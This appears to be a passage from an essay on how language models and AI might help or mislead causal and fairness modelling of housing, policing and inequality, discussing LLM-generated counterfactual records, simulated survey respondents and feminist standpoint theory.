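Language models can also write counterfactuals without a causal model. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses a small model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite a person's record as it would have been if the person's race had been different. The instructions were to change only features that race could plausibly affect, to avoid stereotypes, and to keep the changes minimal and realistic. The records describe young children with a possible urinary tract infection and Florida defendants in the COMPAS data.

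Nobody can observe a true counterfactual record, so Anderson and colleagues checked each counterfactual record against a graph that a causal discovery algorithm had learned from the same data. They kept the records that did not violate the graph, which were 271 of 398 for the children and 2,853 of 3,696 for the defendants. The algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes, and they treat the check as a practical proxy. If the language model and the algorithm both miss an effect of segregation, the record still passes the check.

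They used the pairs of actual and counterfactual records to adjust the internal activity of a separate prediction program. This reduced the average effect of race on its predictions by 2 to 9 percentage points, mostly without a significant loss of accuracy. Pairs that differed only in the race label had larger effects, but in one of four tests they made the predictions depend more on race. The experiment shows that such pairs can change a predictor's behaviour, but they could do so even if the counterfactual records were false.

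The instructions also tend to produce shallow counterfactuals. Suppose a Black defendant from a heavily policed district has five earlier offences on his record. A minimal change might reduce the number to four, but if the city had never been segregated, his schooling, neighbours and contact with the police might all have been different. Stereotypes are also hard to avoid. A lower number could reflect the effect of policing or a prejudice about Black people and crime. The record looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer would need to know why the number was changed.

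### Simulated populations

Language models could in principle play the landlords, lenders and tenants in a model of disinvestment. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether the models can answer surveys like real people. Researchers can check the simulated answers against real ones, which is a better standard of correctness than they have for the graphs and records above.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, which covered 28 countries, from their recorded attributes. The models answered 15 questions about attitudes. The attributes accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in real people's answers, and 2.4 to 3.2 times as much in the simulated answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a larger exaggeration using American survey data. People's political views explain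 about 10 per cent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

The opinions of these simulated people depend too much on their group labels. A simulation in which political views nearly determine someone's opinion of banks comes close to the view of groups that Young rejected.

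A simulation with too little variety within a group can also make the wrong prediction about a whole neighbourhood, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds suggests. Suppose 100 households live on a street, and each will move out once a certain number of the others have gone. If these numbers run from 0 to 99, the household with 0 leaves first, which makes the household with 1 leave, and so on until the street is empty. A simulation that gives every household roughly the average number, 50, would wrongly predict that nobody leaves.

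*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which training on real people's survey answers, or basing each simulated person on an interview, made the simulations more faithful. It also cites a study in which a conventional statistical model did as well as the best simulated respondents. For small groups, there may be too few real answers to check the simulations against. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that simulated respondents flatten groups, but this audit left out many small groups and combinations of attributes because its surveys could not support the comparison. It warns that the flattening may be worse for them.

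Even a perfect imitation of survey answers would not show how people behave, because what people say can differ from what they do. A landlord may sincerely tell an interviewer that he treats all tenants alike and still answer some tenants' calls later than others. To test a simulated housing market, researchers would need records of what landlords, lenders and tenants did when conditions changed.

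### Who knows what about a society

Several feminist theorists have argued that what people know about a society depends partly on their position in it. Donna Haraway called this "situated knowledges". Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because this can expose what dominant groups take for granted. Young applied the idea to democratic debate. She thought that people know from experience how their position relates to other positions and how the institutions around them work, and that they have their own view of the society's history and their physical surroundings. An account of the housing market, for example, needs facts known to people in different positions. A tenant may know that repairs stop a few months before the rent goes up, while her landlord knows which loan he has to refinance that year.

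Young thought that disadvantaged people, too, can misunderstand causes or blame the wrong person. But powerful groups can more easily turn their view into accepted knowledge, because few people can challenge it. She concluded that objectivity requires people in different positions to question and correct one another.

A language model learns from texts that people wrote and kept. Courts, banks and economists publish a lot about evictions, but a family that moves out before the hearing may leave no text, so the model learns about such families mainly from other people's descriptions. Zanna and Sano warn that social biases in web text can make a language model infer causes from stereotypes. In their test, both simpler language-model methods added the false arrow from age to income.

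A defender could reply that analysts' own social positions also limit the explanations they consider. A team of economists may never have rented a damp flat, and will have read far fewer accounts by tenants, prisoners and care workers than a language model was trained on. The model may suggest explanations the team would have missed, which is a good reason to use it for drafting, especially if the analyst asks for explanations that tenants have given and officials have disputed. But the model does not supply facts that tenants know and nobody has written down.

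Testimony can supply some of these facts. Language models could interview thousands of residents in their own languages, more cheaply than most research teams could with human interviewers. But whoever designs the interview still chooses most of the questions. If the tool belongs to their landlord or the police, residents may also hide what they know, for example that more people live in a flat than the lease allows.

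Involving residents in building the model goes further than interviewing them, because they can object when an analyst misreads their accounts or omits repairs from the graph. *Necessary for What?* similarly recommends working with the groups concerned to study which errors matter. But people with time for meetings may differ from their neighbours, and members of the same group often disagree. Landlords and tenants can also agree on a false explanation, so the model still needs testing against evidence.

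### Limits that better AI can remove

AI could most clearly help groups that lack technical expertise. A tenants' union that cannot afford a statistician could ask a language model to draft a causal graph, explain each equation in ordinary language and suggest what objections a hostile expert would raise.

AI can also save much of the work of drafting and comparing models. The method of Nagesh and colleagues needed three requests and fewer than 4,000 tokens for a graph of 20 variables, whereas querying every pair of variables took 190 requests. An analyst could repeat an audit under thousands of graphs and report which verdicts hold across them. But many drafts from one language model may share an omission. In the Alzheimer's test, only one of fifteen drafts contained the arrow from sex to brain volume, so a majority vote among them would have removed it.

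Much of the information needed for models of places already exists in separate eviction files, property registers, school budgets and planning records. AI could read scanned documents, match names and addresses that are spelled differently across them, and assemble a history of each district. Using the records would still require permission from the offices that hold them, and residents may have good reasons to object to combining them.

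### Limits that better AI cannot remove alone

Some models fit all the available evidence equally well, and better reasoning alone cannot show which is correct. AI could also help find new evidence. It could search the world's archives for school lotteries, boundary changes and court orders that altered one cause at a time, and it could design cheaper experiments. Many questions about society may be open only because nobody has looked in the right place. New evidence of this kind could help considerably where reformers need only average effects. But a state has to agree before anyone can experiment with its school funding, and no experiment can settle a counterfactual about one particular student.

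Processes that nobody recorded are a different problem, although most events leave traces. An AI system might reconstruct decades of disinvestment from old photographs, newspaper advertisements and tax rolls, even if the banks destroyed their files. Where no traces survive, the system has to fill the gaps with assumptions. In the earlier example, two districts had equal crime, but the police recorded half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. If the system assumes that the police recorded the same share in both, it will add missing offenders in proportion to the recorded ones, so the completed data will still show twice as much crime in the first district. An analyst might mistake the completed data for new evidence.

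Contested moral choices are less certain to remain beyond AI. A system that reasoned about ethics better than people do might find arguments that nearly everyone accepted, or show that a dispute rested on a factual mistake. But being right about a moral question does not give a system the authority to settle it for others. Tenants can claim a say in the rules of their building even if somebody else would write better ones. Okanović and colleagues leave such choices to the user of their main tool, which generates fictional profiles of people and removes the effects that the user considers unfair. In their artificial census data, the rates of low salary for men and women differed by about 9 percentage points. When the user exempted effects through education from removal, a gap of about 4 points remained. Making the tool more intelligent would not by itself give it the right to decide whether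 that exemption was justified.

Finally, societies change in response to models of them. Including a model's own influence in its predictions sometimes solves this problem, but it can leave more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a bank publishes a forecast of defaults in a poor district. If the forecast is below 10 per cent, other lenders stay, local businesses survive and 5 per cent of borrowers default. If it is 10 per cent or more, lenders withdraw and 15 per cent default. An AI system that included these effects could calculate that a forecast of either 5 or 15 per cent would come true. Both would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, and the choice determines what happens to the district.

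The system would also have to predict how lenders will respond, and it can learn this only from their past responses. People may behave differently once they understand what a new system measures. A landlord who learns that an audit counts evictions can stop renewing leases instead of evicting tenants. An AI system that received new data every week might soon detect the change, but by then some tenants would already have lost their homes.
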